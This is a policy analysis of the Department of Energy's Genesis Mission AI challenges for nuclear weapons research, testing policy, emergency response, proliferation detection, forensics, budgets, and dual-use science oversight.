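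Williams told Congress that NNSA would build two new test beds in Nevada for subcritical experiments and upgrade the laser facility for higher fusion yields. For fiscal 2027 he requested $914 million for the fusion programme and $1.5 billion for the programme that includes the Nevada work. A three-year-old energy startup is also building a fusion plant in Albuquerque. By the end of the decade, its developers want to expose weapon parts there to stresses like those of a nuclear blast, according to nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report.

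Experiments of this kind can be rare and slow to arrange. According to the magazine that published Bartman's article, one recent Los Alamos series on plutonium was the first of its kind since 2007, and the laboratory completed another experiment only after eight years of obstacles.

### Software that plans the next shot

DOE blames part of the backlog on slow design, documentation and analysis of experiments. It proposes a "facility operating system" in which AI agents schedule experiments, adjust them as they run and combine the measurements with simulations. Each facility would have a digital twin, and people would approve important steps.

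An AI agent could help most in choosing which experiment to do. Suppose two theories give different values for how strongly a metal resists being crushed. At moderate pressure they predict readings of 5.0 and 5.1, but the instrument can be wrong by 0.3, so an experiment there couldn't show which theory is better. At a higher pressure they predict 7 and 9, and one experiment could decide between them. The agent could make thousands of such comparisons with a surrogate model, then check the best few in a full simulation. After the experiment, it would update the theories and suggest another experiment.

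"Real time" means different things at different facilities. An explosive experiment ends long before anyone could approve a change, so software can adjust the cameras and timing beforehand but can't redirect the blast. A laser that fires repeatedly gives the software more chances to learn between shots.

An agent also has far fewer chances to recover from a bad choice in a series of plutonium experiments than it did in the MIT catalyst search, which involved thousands of tests. The weapons laboratories have used AI agents to help design fusion targets, but when a design looks promising on a computer, someone still has to make the target, install it and fire the laser.

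DOE expects the software to increase the number of experiments a facility can run and reduce the number it needs, but gives no figure for either. Both are possible if researchers learn more from each shot. Reducing the number of experiments is risky, however, because managers could trust a confident prediction and cancel an experiment that would have proved it wrong. A sensible policy would reserve some shots for testing confident predictions, because agents that look only for uncertainty would seldom test those.

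Tri-Valley CAREs argues that scheduling software could overlook practical limits such as maintenance, training and waste handling, and put pressure on the people who run the facilities to do more experiments. The concern is fair, because the system is meant to minimise the time between shots. The agents would need to treat those limits as fixed, and operators would need the authority to refuse a schedule.

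### Learning from few, old and uneven tests

A thousand nuclear tests is a small dataset for machine learning. A neural network can have millions of adjustable values, and many different combinations of them could reproduce the old test results very well. Those combinations might still give very different predictions for a new design.

The tests also weren't a fair sample of warheads. A former NNSA chief scientist has pointed out that they usually took place in conditions that favoured success. A model trained on them would have few examples of failure and little information about how close a weapon can come to failing. Scientists designed the tests for different purposes over nearly five decades, and their instruments changed during that time, so two readings with the same label may not be comparable.

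The oldest pits in today's stockpile were only about 14 years old when testing stopped in 1992. Nobody has exploded a warhead with a pit as old as those are now, so the archive also cannot show how one would explode. NNSA is using AI to create digital twins of existing weapons that predict how they age, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. Predictions about old plutonium have to come from laboratory measurements and subcritical experiments, and the archive can only be used to check the codes against tests of younger weapons.

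Scientists can reduce these problems by building known physical laws into the models and training them on simulations as well as test results. The best check would be to leave some old tests out of the training data and compare the model's predictions with the actual results. Leaving out a whole family of weapons would give a better idea of how the model might handle an unfamiliar design than leaving out tests at random, since a randomly chosen test might closely resemble one in the training data. If the predictions failed, the laboratories would at least learn where the model is unreliable.

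### US testing policy in late 2026

By October 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear tests, but Trump had not withdrawn his threat to resume them. The word "test" causes much of the confusion. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has spoken of subcritical experiments, which the country already conducts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States has signed but not ratified, prohibits any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

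State Department officials have interpreted Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" more aggressively. In February, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said the country was ready for low-yield tests to match secret ones by China and Russia, but he gave no date and ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, SpaceWar). The Hoover Institution understands the officials to mean tests no larger than those they accuse China and Russia of conducting.

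American officials say China set off a nuclear explosion equal to ten tons of TNT on 22 June 2020. China denies it, and international monitoring data neither confirm nor rule it out, according to Kimball (2026) in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing, but he accepts that instruments could miss a very small explosion.

NNSA has sent mixed signals about nuclear testing. On 11 February, its defence programmes chief, David Beck, sent the laboratories and plants a memo on objectives they could achieve by the end of 2028. *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity* (Salem, 2026) reports that one objective was to "execute the president's directive" on testing. The memo shows that NNSA expects to be asked to do something about testing, but it doesn't specify an explosion. Asked about the memo, a spokesperson said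 that Trump makes the decisions about testing. In late March, the State Department's top arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, said the administration was "still assessing" (Salem, 2026, *State Department arms control head*). NNSA's fiscal 2027 budget request then included no line item for nuclear testing (Exchange Monitor, 2026, *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item*).

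The law is also disputed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 keeps a ban on testing that ends if a foreign state tests after a given date. The Washington Times (2025) concluded that this would let the government resume underground tests. *Rep. Titus Statement on Passage of the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, published by Representative Dina Titus's office, says the act contains measures to block Trump's plans. The date is crucial because a ban that counts foreign tests from 1996 would already have lapsed, as North Korea has tested several times since 2006.

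Titus, a Nevada Democrat, seems to have found the act insufficient. In April 2026 she asked for the next year's bill to ban testing outright, reminding colleagues that her state had hosted more than 900 tests (Titus (2026), in *Member Day Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee*). In June another Nevada member, Horsford, proposed counting only foreign tests that took place after a new law took effect (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). To order a US test, the president would need either such a foreign test or a technical reason, and would have to notify Congress at least 180 days ahead. The Senate committee's bill leaves testing policy unchanged, according to *In Committee, Rosen Helps Advance Bipartisan National Defense Bill* (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen).

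The administration is also trying diplomacy. In October it was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, similarly suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors at one another's subcritical experiments to confirm that none produced a forbidden chain reaction.

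### Whether AI strengthens the case for testing

AI should weaken the technical case for testing warheads already in the stockpile, because better records and more informative experiments would answer some of the remaining doubts without a nuclear explosion. NNSA and the laboratories already reject that case. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), Hruby says low-yield tests would provide additional information but stockpile stewardship doesn't need them.

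The archive could also raise doubts about simulation. Herbert Lin told Scientific American that it must contain interesting things nobody has found. One might be an old test result that scientists can't explain with today's codes. They would want to know about it, but someone who already favoured testing could cite it as evidence that simulation isn't enough. Untested new designs would add to the pressure to test.

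Models with little data generally gain a lot from each new result, and supporters of testing could also use this as an argument. But the tests now under discussion would be a poor source of data. An explosion equivalent to ten tons of TNT is more than a thousand times smaller than the one that destroyed Hiroshima. It could improve knowledge of how a chain reaction begins but would provide little information about a weapon at full power.

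If the United States resumed full nuclear tests, its rivals would probably learn more from testing than it would. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that other countries would follow a US return to testing and get a chance to catch up. AI strengthens this objection because, if software can extract more knowledge from each old test, the country with the most records benefits most when no country conducts new tests.

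The administration's main argument is about equality with rivals, and none of this answers it. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, quotes DiNanno as saying that Trump was responding to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoriums. Better American simulations will not persuade someone who thinks the United States should not accept limits that its rivals ignore.

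AI could affect that argument by helping to determine whether the rivals are testing. DOE expects the archive to support treaty verification, and records of hundreds of Nevada explosions could help train software to tell a small nuclear test from an earthquake. But most of those explosions were far larger than ten tons, and seismic waves travel differently through the rock in Nevada than in western China. Even good software might be unable to distinguish a tiny nuclear explosion from a chemical one at a distance, so inspectors would probably have to visit the site.

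## Detecting, tracking and tracing nuclear threats

NNSA watches for dangers from outside the American arsenal in several ways, including telling a tiny foreign nuclear test from a chemical explosion. Three of its eight entries on the February list concern such dangers. DOE wants AI to help emergency teams respond to nuclear incidents (number 20), find signs of secret weapons work or missing material (number 24), and trace nuclear material to its source (number 26). DOE also describes all of this work, which most people would call protective, as a way to strengthen deterrence.

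### What the emergency teams do

Federal law requires NNSA's Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) to respond to accidents involving American nuclear weapons, protect public health and safety, and do forensic work on nuclear incidents, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026). Most of its members have other government jobs as scientists, law enforcement officers or regulators. WGCU News (2024) compared the group to a volunteer fire department whose volunteers hold high-level security clearances.

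NEST also looks for radiation at large public events. In summer 2026, its members worked alongside the FBI and the Secret Service in 11 World Cup cities and at the 250th anniversary celebrations in Washington, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026). The pilots and scientists who fly its radiation-measuring aircraft are on call at all hours (NNSA's *Aerial Measuring System (AMS)*).

The Department of Energy says these teams now depend on manual review and "static AI models" that adapt poorly to new data. The department wants to replace them with a system that keeps learning and combines radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports into a running estimate of the risk.

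Suppose a sensor outside a stadium detects radiation. One specialist might identify the substance, another run a model of the wind, and a third ask the intelligence agencies about threats. The proposed system would do all this at once. If the substance was one that hospitals give to patients and nobody had reported a threat, the system would rate the risk as low. If it matched a source stolen the week before, the system would estimate how many people were downwind and how uncertain that estimate was. An official would then decide whether to clear the stadium.

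### From days to hours

DOE promises to cut the time from detection to response "from days to hours" but doesn't say which part of the work now takes days. According to a briefing by the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (2026), its regional teams can be ready to leave within two hours of a call during working hours and within four at other times, so the part that takes days is probably collecting and interpreting data.

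Old software is one known cause of delay. A program NNSA uses to assess radioactive contamination can't exchange data with other emergency tools, so analysts have to move the data by hand. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million project, begun in December 2025, to move this program to a shared cloud platform. The money also pays for wildfire monitoring and for testing AI models. Connecting the existing programs might save a good deal of time before any new AI model is ready.

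A system that keeps learning during an emergency is also harder to test than a fixed one, because the version in use may differ from the version that passed testing. Someone could also deliberately feed it false readings. DOE plans to have testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, and it wants people to approve important steps, though they may have to do so very quickly. Under DOE's August 2026 order, NEST's director can depart from the department's rules immediately when lives are at stake, and has 24 hours to explain the decision in writing. That is sensible in a crisis, but it could let officials act on a mistaken risk estimate before anyone has reviewed it.

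### Searching for secret weapons work

Most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. DOE expects the spread of nuclear power to produce more data than analysts can check by hand. Its proposed models would search satellite images, sensor readings, public sources and government records for anything unusual, then prepare a file of evidence with a confidence score.

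The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* divides a human analyst's work into four steps: establishing the context, collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. DOE's system would automate much of this and add other kinds of evidence. For example, a model might detect that a factory had added a second fence and a large new power supply. An AI agent could then look up the owner's imports, search the local news and compare the site with known nuclear plants. An analyst would receive all this evidence and decide whether it suggested a weapons programme or an ordinary expansion.

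The best recent results come from a much narrower task. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards system, review video from cameras inside nuclear plants to check that nobody has diverted material. A new AI tool cut the number of events they had to examine closely over six months from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, the European Commission's science service, built the tool and says it still finds everything that matters. That claim is crucial because inspectors will no longer look closely at the other 689 events.

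*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model for each camera and each area of interest, because equipment and activities differ too much between plants for one general model. Inspectors label the training examples. This works because the camera never moves and the inspectors know what normal activity in the room looks like. DOE's system, by contrast, would have to find activities that a government was trying to hide, possibly at sites no inspector had ever visited.

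Satellite images are also less informative than video from inside a plant, because they can show a building but not what people do inside it. *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* describes a model that found most of the structures of interest in high-resolution images, with some false positives. At the Nevada test site, underground work with conventional explosives is nearly impossible to distinguish from a very small nuclear experiment by satellite images alone, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening nuclear test ban monitoring and verification*.

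### Whether AI helps the hiders more

AI could also help a government conceal a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, represent the contest with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P(t) is a government's ability to evade detection at time t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. With P initially set at 20 and D at 50, the index begins at −30 and detection has the advantage. If the index rises above zero, a secret programme is more likely to succeed than to fail.

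The result depends on how P and D grow. Allison and Herzog expect P to rise quickly and then level off, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI regardless of its effect on nuclear security. They expect D to rise in occasional jumps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. For instance, the discovery of Iraq's large secret programme in 1991 led to wider powers for inspectors. New detection software can also sit unused for years while agencies test it and argue over access to data.

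The starting values are arbitrary, and Allison and Herzog present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Their argument is weaker for producing bomb material, which usually needs large buildings or releases detectable traces, than for the final assembly of a weapon, which can take place in a small laboratory. In their terms, a successful Genesis system would be one jump in D. In its budget request, DOE similarly warns that adversaries could use AI to hide weapons work or make it easier.

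### A 99 percent accurate detector

Secret weapons programmes are very rare, so even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that software checks a million satellite images, ten of which show secret weapons work, and that it flags 99 percent of the real cases and clears 99 percent of the innocent ones.

It would flag 9.9 of the ten real cases on average. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,990 images, or about 10,000. The chance that any one alarm is real would therefore be 9.9 divided by about 10,010, or roughly one in a thousand.

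More checks can improve these odds greatly. The table assumes that every check is 99 percent accurate and that each makes its mistakes independently of the others:

| Checks passed | Real cases still flagged | Innocent images still flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

This is the best argument for combining satellite images with sensors and other records, as DOE proposes. But the benefit depends on the checks being independent. If a news report relied on the same misleading satellite image, it would repeat the mistake while seeming to confirm the alarm. Each extra check also misses a few more real cases.

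The example supports Lin's warning in Scientific American against treating AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". An official who heard that the detector was 99 percent accurate could easily assume that an alarm was 99 percent likely to be real, overestimating the likelihood by a factor of about a thousand. An official might also take the absence of an alarm as proof that a country had nothing to hide.

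The detector would still help people decide where to look. It would cut a million images to about 10,000 while missing very few real cases. Its alarms would also be much more likely to be correct when there was already good reason for suspicion. If half the sites on a short list were hiding weapons work, 99 percent of its alarms would be correct. Similarly, a NEST radiation alarm is far more likely to indicate a real threat after an unexplained explosion than during an ordinary football match.

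DOE's confidence scores would help only if they took account of how rare real cases are. About nine in ten alarms with a score of 90 percent should prove real. NNSA would struggle to check this because it has so few confirmed cases to compare with the scores. Sokolov's *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (2021) listed accuracy and false alarms as problems in the IAEA's AI work. The *White Paper on Software Infrastructure for Advanced Nuclear Physics Computing* (2025) includes "reliable detection of rare events" among the subjects NNSA's nonproliferation office was still researching.

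### How investigators trace nuclear material

When police seize nuclear material or a bomb goes off, investigators try to work out where the material came from. They measure its isotopes (forms of an element with different masses), the traces of other substances in it, and the size and shape of its grains. These features reflect the material's source and how a plant processed it. Investigators then compare the results with samples of known origin. NNSA keeps a National Nuclear Materials Archive for this purpose, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

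DOE wants AI to combine photographs, radiation measurements and grain shapes, and to infer which processes could have made a sample. It also wants portable tools so that investigators can begin work at the scene and avoid delays of several days in processing samples.

A recent study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of DOE's laboratories, shows how much AI can improve an early step, identifying the isotopes in a sample. Many radioactive isotopes give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which appear as peaks in a measurement. Different isotopes can have peaks that nearly coincide, so software often reports some that aren't there. Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, trained models on about 1,600 measurements covering 65 isotopes. They compared the best model with standard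 commercial software:

| Measure | Best AI model | Standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Main data: reported isotopes that were really present | 98% | 75% |
| Main data: isotopes present that it found | 96% | 96% |
| 123 newer measurements: reported isotopes that were really present | 92% | 68% |
| 123 newer measurements: isotopes present that it found | 92% | 97% |

The AI produced far fewer false reports, but it missed more isotopes on the newer measurements. It did worse with isotopes that were rare in its training data. It also missed one isotope in some samples where it occurred with others in a combination that appeared fewer than ten times in that data. A real incident could easily involve an unusual mixture. The study also used peaks that experts had already checked and corrected by hand, so it doesn't show how a portable tool would perform on its own.

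Other results depend on simulated data. In *Material Identification using Multi-Modal Intrinsic Radiation and Radiography*, Nguyen, Wohlberg and colleagues (2026) identified nuclear material inside one layer of shielding almost perfectly but found two layers harder. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) used 66 million simulated measurements to estimate the size of very small nuclear tests from their debris.

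### Why DOE links tracing to retaliation

Unlike a missile launched at the United States, a bomb smuggled in by truck might give no clue to who supplied it, so a government might hope to help terrorists carry out a nuclear attack without suffering the consequences. DOE wants to remove that hope. It writes that deterrence is possible only if "the very real threat of American retaliation" can hold adversaries to account, and that quick tracing will lead to "decisive American retribution".

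The threat of retaliation is aimed mainly at governments, since terrorists may not care whether they survive. DOE says in its budget request that forensics discourages states from helping such groups "either wittingly or unwittingly". A government that expected to be blamed for a bomb made from its stolen plutonium would have a reason to guard its stocks better.

Faster tracing could also keep the United States from attacking the wrong country, if it produced reliable evidence by the second day after a nuclear explosion in an American city. The president would face enormous pressure to strike back, perhaps before investigators had finished.

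The origin of nuclear material doesn't prove who used it. Thieves might have stolen it, or a government might have used another country's material to shift the blame. Investigators also need samples to compare it with, and a country planning a secret attack would try to keep its material out of any archive. AI can speed up the comparison but can't supply the missing samples. If the software had to choose a country from the archive, it might report the closest match with high confidence even if the material came from somewhere else. A safe tool would need to be able to report that no country in the archive matches.

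DOE writes that investigators can "positively" determine where material came from. It has an incentive to sound certain, because deterrence depends on what other governments believe. In a crisis, the president would need a more candid estimate, and allies would want to see the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues made a useful start on explaining the reasoning by showing which peaks in a measurement led their models to each answer.

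### A flat budget with large changes inside it

NNSA's nonproliferation account would barely grow in fiscal 2027, despite the large increase the agency wants for weapons activities. The request is for $2.39 billion, after $2.37 billion in 2026 and $2.40 billion in 2025. The lines closest to the three challenges change much more than the total:

| Part of the account | 2026 (millions) | 2027 request (millions) | Change |
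|---|---|---|---|
| NEST and incident response | $268 | $321 | +20% |
| Forensic operations | $63 | $83 | +32% |
| Forensics research | $38 | $30 | −21% |
| Research on detecting weapons programmes | $300 | $296 | −1% |
| Detecting nuclear smuggling | $181 | $136 | −25% |
| Whole account | $2,367 | $2,390 | +1% |

These figures show that DOE wants to spend more on responding to incidents and tracing material, and less on helping other countries stop smugglers. DOE attributes the cut in anti-smuggling work to extra money Congress provided in 2026, some of which will pay for work in 2027. That can't fully explain the cut, because DOE's projection for 2031 is $148 million, still well below the 2026 figure. None of the account's budget lines is labelled as Genesis money, so the figures don't show what the challenges will cost.

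The two forensics budget lines together would rise by about 13 percent. NNSA plans to turn laboratory methods into tools that responders can carry, which closely matches the Genesis entry. The cut in research could leave NNSA with fewer new methods to adapt later.

Part of the account is also moving towards weapons production. Funding for managing surplus plutonium would fall by $68 million, mainly because NNSA is transferring a processing operation at Los Alamos to the programme that makes plutonium pits. NNSA is also cancelling a plutonium disposal project at Savannah River and giving the equipment to the new pit plant there.

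### Protection or part of deterrence

The article's headline about nuclear weapons describes these three entries poorly. Scoles herself writes that several of the challenges aim at "protecting people from nuclear threats", and a country without nuclear weapons would want much of the same technology. Euratom already uses AI to check civilian plants, and DOE hopes to share its emergency-response tools with civilian responders and other countries.

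DOE's wording supports a more military reading of its nonproliferation work. In its budget request, the department says the nonproliferation account works with weapons activities to deter attacks on the United States. Matt Napoli, who runs the nonproliferation office, said in an NNSA (2025) announcement that university research the agency funds was "fundamentally contributing to U.S. strategic deterrence". When NNSA asked companies for ideas about Genesis, it named faster weapons development and better nonproliferation as parts of the same mission.

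Some of this may be meant to win support for protective work under an administration that values military strength. In the emergency-response entry, for example, DOE claims a benefit for deterrence but doesn't explain how faster crisis analysis would deter an attack. The claim is stronger for forensics, where retaliation is central to DOE's case, although the same methods also help to prosecute smugglers.

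Nonproliferation work is harder to classify because how governments use the findings matters as much as how they obtain them. NNSA's research on detecting foreign weapons programmes serves "warfighting, intelligence, and nonproliferation missions" and includes monitoring other countries' warheads. Evidence of a hidden plant could lead to an inspection, sanctions or an air strike. Allison and Herzog cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a reason to detect secret work early. NNSA's 2027 budget request includes money to help the IAEA verify what remains of Iran's programme.

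## Science challenges that also have military uses

Besides counting seven nuclear challenges, Scoles reports a broader claim. Bahrad Sokhansanj told Scientific American that the rest of the list is closer to national security than it first appears, because much of the science DOE wants to accelerate is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. He is right, but almost any large programme in physics and engineering would fit that description. It is more useful to ask how a civilian project would help the military. There are three main ways:

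- direct use, when the armed forces or NNSA adopt the result itself, such as a chip that withstands radiation
- shared staff and machines, when the same physicists, lasers or computers do both civilian and weapons work
- economic strength, when a project makes the country richer or less dependent on foreign suppliers

Sokhansanj's examples concern direct use and economic strength. He says that work on accelerators and advanced factories will have "other applications", and that the United States wants to supply more of its own minerals and manufactured goods.

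### Four challenges compared

The military connection varies a great deal, even among the challenges critics are most likely to mention. The table compares what the Department of Energy wrote about four of them in February with each one's closest military link.

| Challenge | What DOE promises | What DOE writes about security | Closest military link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerators | Less time spent tuning beams, and faster discoveries in physics and medicine | Nothing | Shared staff and machines |
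| Microelectronics | Faster design of more efficient chips | Lists "national security applications" among the benefits | Direct use |
| Critical minerals | More domestic supply, and substitutes for scarce materials | Foreign dependence "threatens national security" | Economic strength |
| Fusion | Steady power for the grid | Mentions only energy security | Direct use and shared machines, mainly in laser fusion |

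Scoles identifies a military use for accelerators, writing that they can help show how particles inside a weapon behave. The X-ray machines at Los Alamos's DARHT facility are also electron accelerators. Software that steadies a civilian beam might help there too, but it would probably need reworking because DARHT fires only a few pulses in each explosive test. Many civilian accelerators run for hours and give the software far more data.

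The overlap in staff is easier to see. According to Berkeley Lab, Los Alamos leads a Genesis project on self-adjusting accelerator facilities, and Livermore leads one on laser-driven accelerators. Two private companies and Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory, lead other projects under the same challenge.

DOE is more open about microelectronics. Its March call for research proposals, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), includes a topic on electronics for harsh environments "where there is no possibility of replacement or service". The department's high-energy physics office sponsors the topic, presumably for particle detectors, but the description fits a satellite or a warhead equally well. When Scoles wrote her article, readers had to infer a link to nuclear weapons, but DOE has since made it explicit in its revised list.

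DOE gives security as a reason for its work on critical minerals, saying it wants to rely less on "adversarial nations". The minerals have military uses. Rare-earth magnets, for example, go into missiles and fighter aircraft as well as electric cars. But DOE names no weapon, and it plans general tools for finding deposits, separating metals and designing substitutes. Another tool would predict how a political crisis abroad might disrupt mineral markets. The main link to defense is economic, because a new mine could supply carmakers as easily as arms makers.

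The link between fusion research and weapons depends on the method. Most of the fusion topics in the funding call concern the materials, fuel and engineering of a power plant. These have few obvious weapons uses, apart from work on tritium, a form of hydrogen that would fuel the plants and that NNSA also supplies for warheads. But the call also invites AI models for inertial fusion, the approach the National Ignition Facility uses in weapons research.

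Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes ignition, which the laboratory first achieved in December 2022, as useful for both stockpile stewardship and fusion energy. In a laboratory report, its director, Kimberly Budil, called the physics essential to its "nuclear deterrence missions" and a step towards carbon-free energy. NNSA's weapons-simulation programme already pays for AI agents that help design fusion targets. A University of Rochester team won a Genesis award for the closely related task of designing implosions, according to the Laboratory for Laser Energetics' *LLE selected for DOE Genesis Mission award to advance AI-driven fusion research*. A better implosion model could help both energy and weapons research, although a power plant would need huge numbers of cheap targets, while weapons scientists need a few very precise ones.

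DOE's wording doesn't reliably indicate how closely a challenge relates to weapons. DOE mentions national security twice in the minerals entry, although that challenge is only loosely linked to weapons, but never in the entries on accelerators and fusion, where some of the work is much more closely linked.

### Why the label proves little

Herbert Lin's point that AI, like computers, can be used in every part of weapons work also suggests a reply to Sokhansanj, because much the same is true of physical science. Weather forecasts help both farmers and bomber crews, and stronger alloys go into both bridges and tanks.

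If economic strength counts as a military use, none of the 26 challenges is purely civilian. Trump writes in his order, as printed in the Federal Register, that the whole mission will strengthen national security and further America's "technological dominance". By that standard, even AI that makes houses cheaper to build contributes to defence. This definition is too broad to identify which challenges need closer attention.

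DOE expects its work on weapon materials to provide a model for safer manufacturing in energy, chemicals and aerospace, but the work is still weapons research. Similarly, accelerator research isn't a weapons project just because it might have a military use.

Three narrower questions are more useful: whether a weapons programme helps pay for the work or plans to use the result, how much more research the result would need, and whether weapons scientists could easily get the same thing elsewhere. By these tests, the microelectronics work and the laser fusion models are fairly close to weapons, and a map of mineral deposits is not.

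NNSA would face few legal obstacles to reusing a civilian result. Under the terms in the funding call, the government can generally use data first produced with the award "for any purpose whatsoever". The government's licence to copyrighted software also covers its contractors, including the companies that run the weapons laboratories. Such terms are common in federal research, so they don't show that NNSA plans to use any particular project.

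### Basic science at a weapons laboratory

Tri-Valley CAREs, the group that monitors Livermore, argues mainly that even projects in basic science or energy may strengthen the staff, facilities, AI models and computers that the laboratory also uses for nuclear weapons. Livermore leads 10 projects in the first phase of Genesis and contributes to 19 others, according to DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026).

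The argument is convincing for some of the ten projects, such as those on laser-plasma experiments and the precise manufacture of fusion targets, because the National Ignition Facility needs similar skills. The group also concludes that Livermore's AI work must be mostly related to weapons, because about 89 percent of the laboratory's budget request for fiscal 2027 is for weapons activities. That may be true of the laboratory as a whole, but the budget share is weak evidence about these ten projects, which won their funding in a competition for the civilian challenges.

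The projects are also small. A first-phase award is $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, which the partners in each team may have to share. The money could help Livermore keep or train a specialist who also works on weapons, but it can't do much for a programme that costs billions of dollars a year.

One of Los Alamos National Laboratory's seven Genesis projects aims to improve water forecasts by modelling the ocean and its ice more accurately. The scientists may share a computer or a programmer with the weapons programme, but that alone doesn't make the project weapons work. If it did, the same research would stop being weapons work when it moved to a university. In the laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026), its director, Thom Mason, says the seven projects will advance national security, energy security and scientific competitiveness,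 but he doesn't say which projects serve which aim.

Tri-Valley CAREs' demands for disclosure are easier to defend. It wants DOE and Livermore to publish the projects' scope, funding, locations and contractors, and any connections to classified or weapons programmes, before the work goes ahead. It also asks whether Genesis will increase the site's use of electricity, water or hazardous materials, and whether any building will need changes to its safety basis.

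The funding call gives the range for each award, which partly answers the question about money. The question about weapons connections is more important. DOE could publish a short statement for each project on whether NNSA helps fund it or expects to use the results. This would take little effort and would settle many arguments about dual use. Some details might be classified, but DOE could often say that a connection exists without describing it.

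### Sokhansanj's case for safeguards

In the article, Sokhansanj worries mainly that dangerous knowledge could spread. If DOE speeds up science, he says, some of the results could be harmful, such as synthetic biology research that shows how to make a biological weapon. He suggests that DOE spend some of the mission's resources on countermeasures, and on cybersecurity to keep hackers from stealing secrets and breakthroughs.

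He had discussed the legal side six months earlier in a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, written with Mackenzie Arnold. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point out that Trump requires DOE to secure the platform and vet its users, but doesn't refer to any specific regulations on dangerous research. Some of those regulations were already being rewritten. In May 2025 Trump had told the White House science office to:

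- revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA
- replace a withdrawn policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens
- plan how to control risky biological research that has no federal funding

By December, the National Institutes of Health and the agriculture department had banned funding for gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but several of the other changes were unfinished. Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that Genesis makes these changes more urgent and gives the government a good opportunity to complete them.

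They also identify cases that federal rules might miss. The government can clearly regulate research it pays for, but it has less control over a private scientist who takes a federal AI model and does the laboratory work independently, or over a company that builds its own similar system. An executive order cannot create new legal authority, so Congress may have to act. Trump also left open who could use the platform and whether it would serve science broadly or mainly national security.

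Their case for better oversight is stronger than Sokhansanj's case for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity protects only information that DOE keeps secret, so it can't stop people from reading a dangerous method in a journal. To prevent that, someone has to consider possible misuse before the team starts the research or publishes it. Countermeasures such as vaccines would be useful however the knowledge had spread.

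DOE has taken some steps in the direction he suggests. Its March call already included cybersecurity for AI-driven research, and the revised list of challenges includes biological threats. Neither step shows how much DOE will spend on protection.

### The rules projects face

Trump's order sets a general standard for outside partners. DOE must vet them and ensure that they follow the rules on classification, privacy and export control. The March funding call is more specific, though it covers only the civilian challenges:

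| Subject | Rule in the funding call |
|---|---|
| Foreign influence | DOE checks the backgrounds of key researchers, and applicants cannot appeal its decision |
| Banned participants | Organisations that the government lists as foreign threats, and people in "malign" foreign recruitment programmes |
| Publication | Teams should make their results public, and readers must have free access to the full text of scientific papers |
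| Commercial secrets | DOE may let a team keep some data private for five years, or sometimes longer |
| Synthetic DNA and RNA | Life-science teams must buy from suppliers that follow the 2024 screening framework |

The competition is still fairly open to foreigners. Researchers do not have to be American citizens, and a foreign institution may join a team but not lead it, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026).

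DOE pays much less attention to misuse of the results. Its scientific reviewers judge a proposal's merit, methods, team and budget, and the commercial potential of applied projects. DOE does not ask them whether someone could use the results to cause harm. The separate security review concentrates on who takes part and whether a foreign government might influence them. A team with no foreign ties could pass both reviews with a project that produced a dangerous biological design. DOE could reduce this risk by asking reviewers to flag such projects for a specialist to examine.

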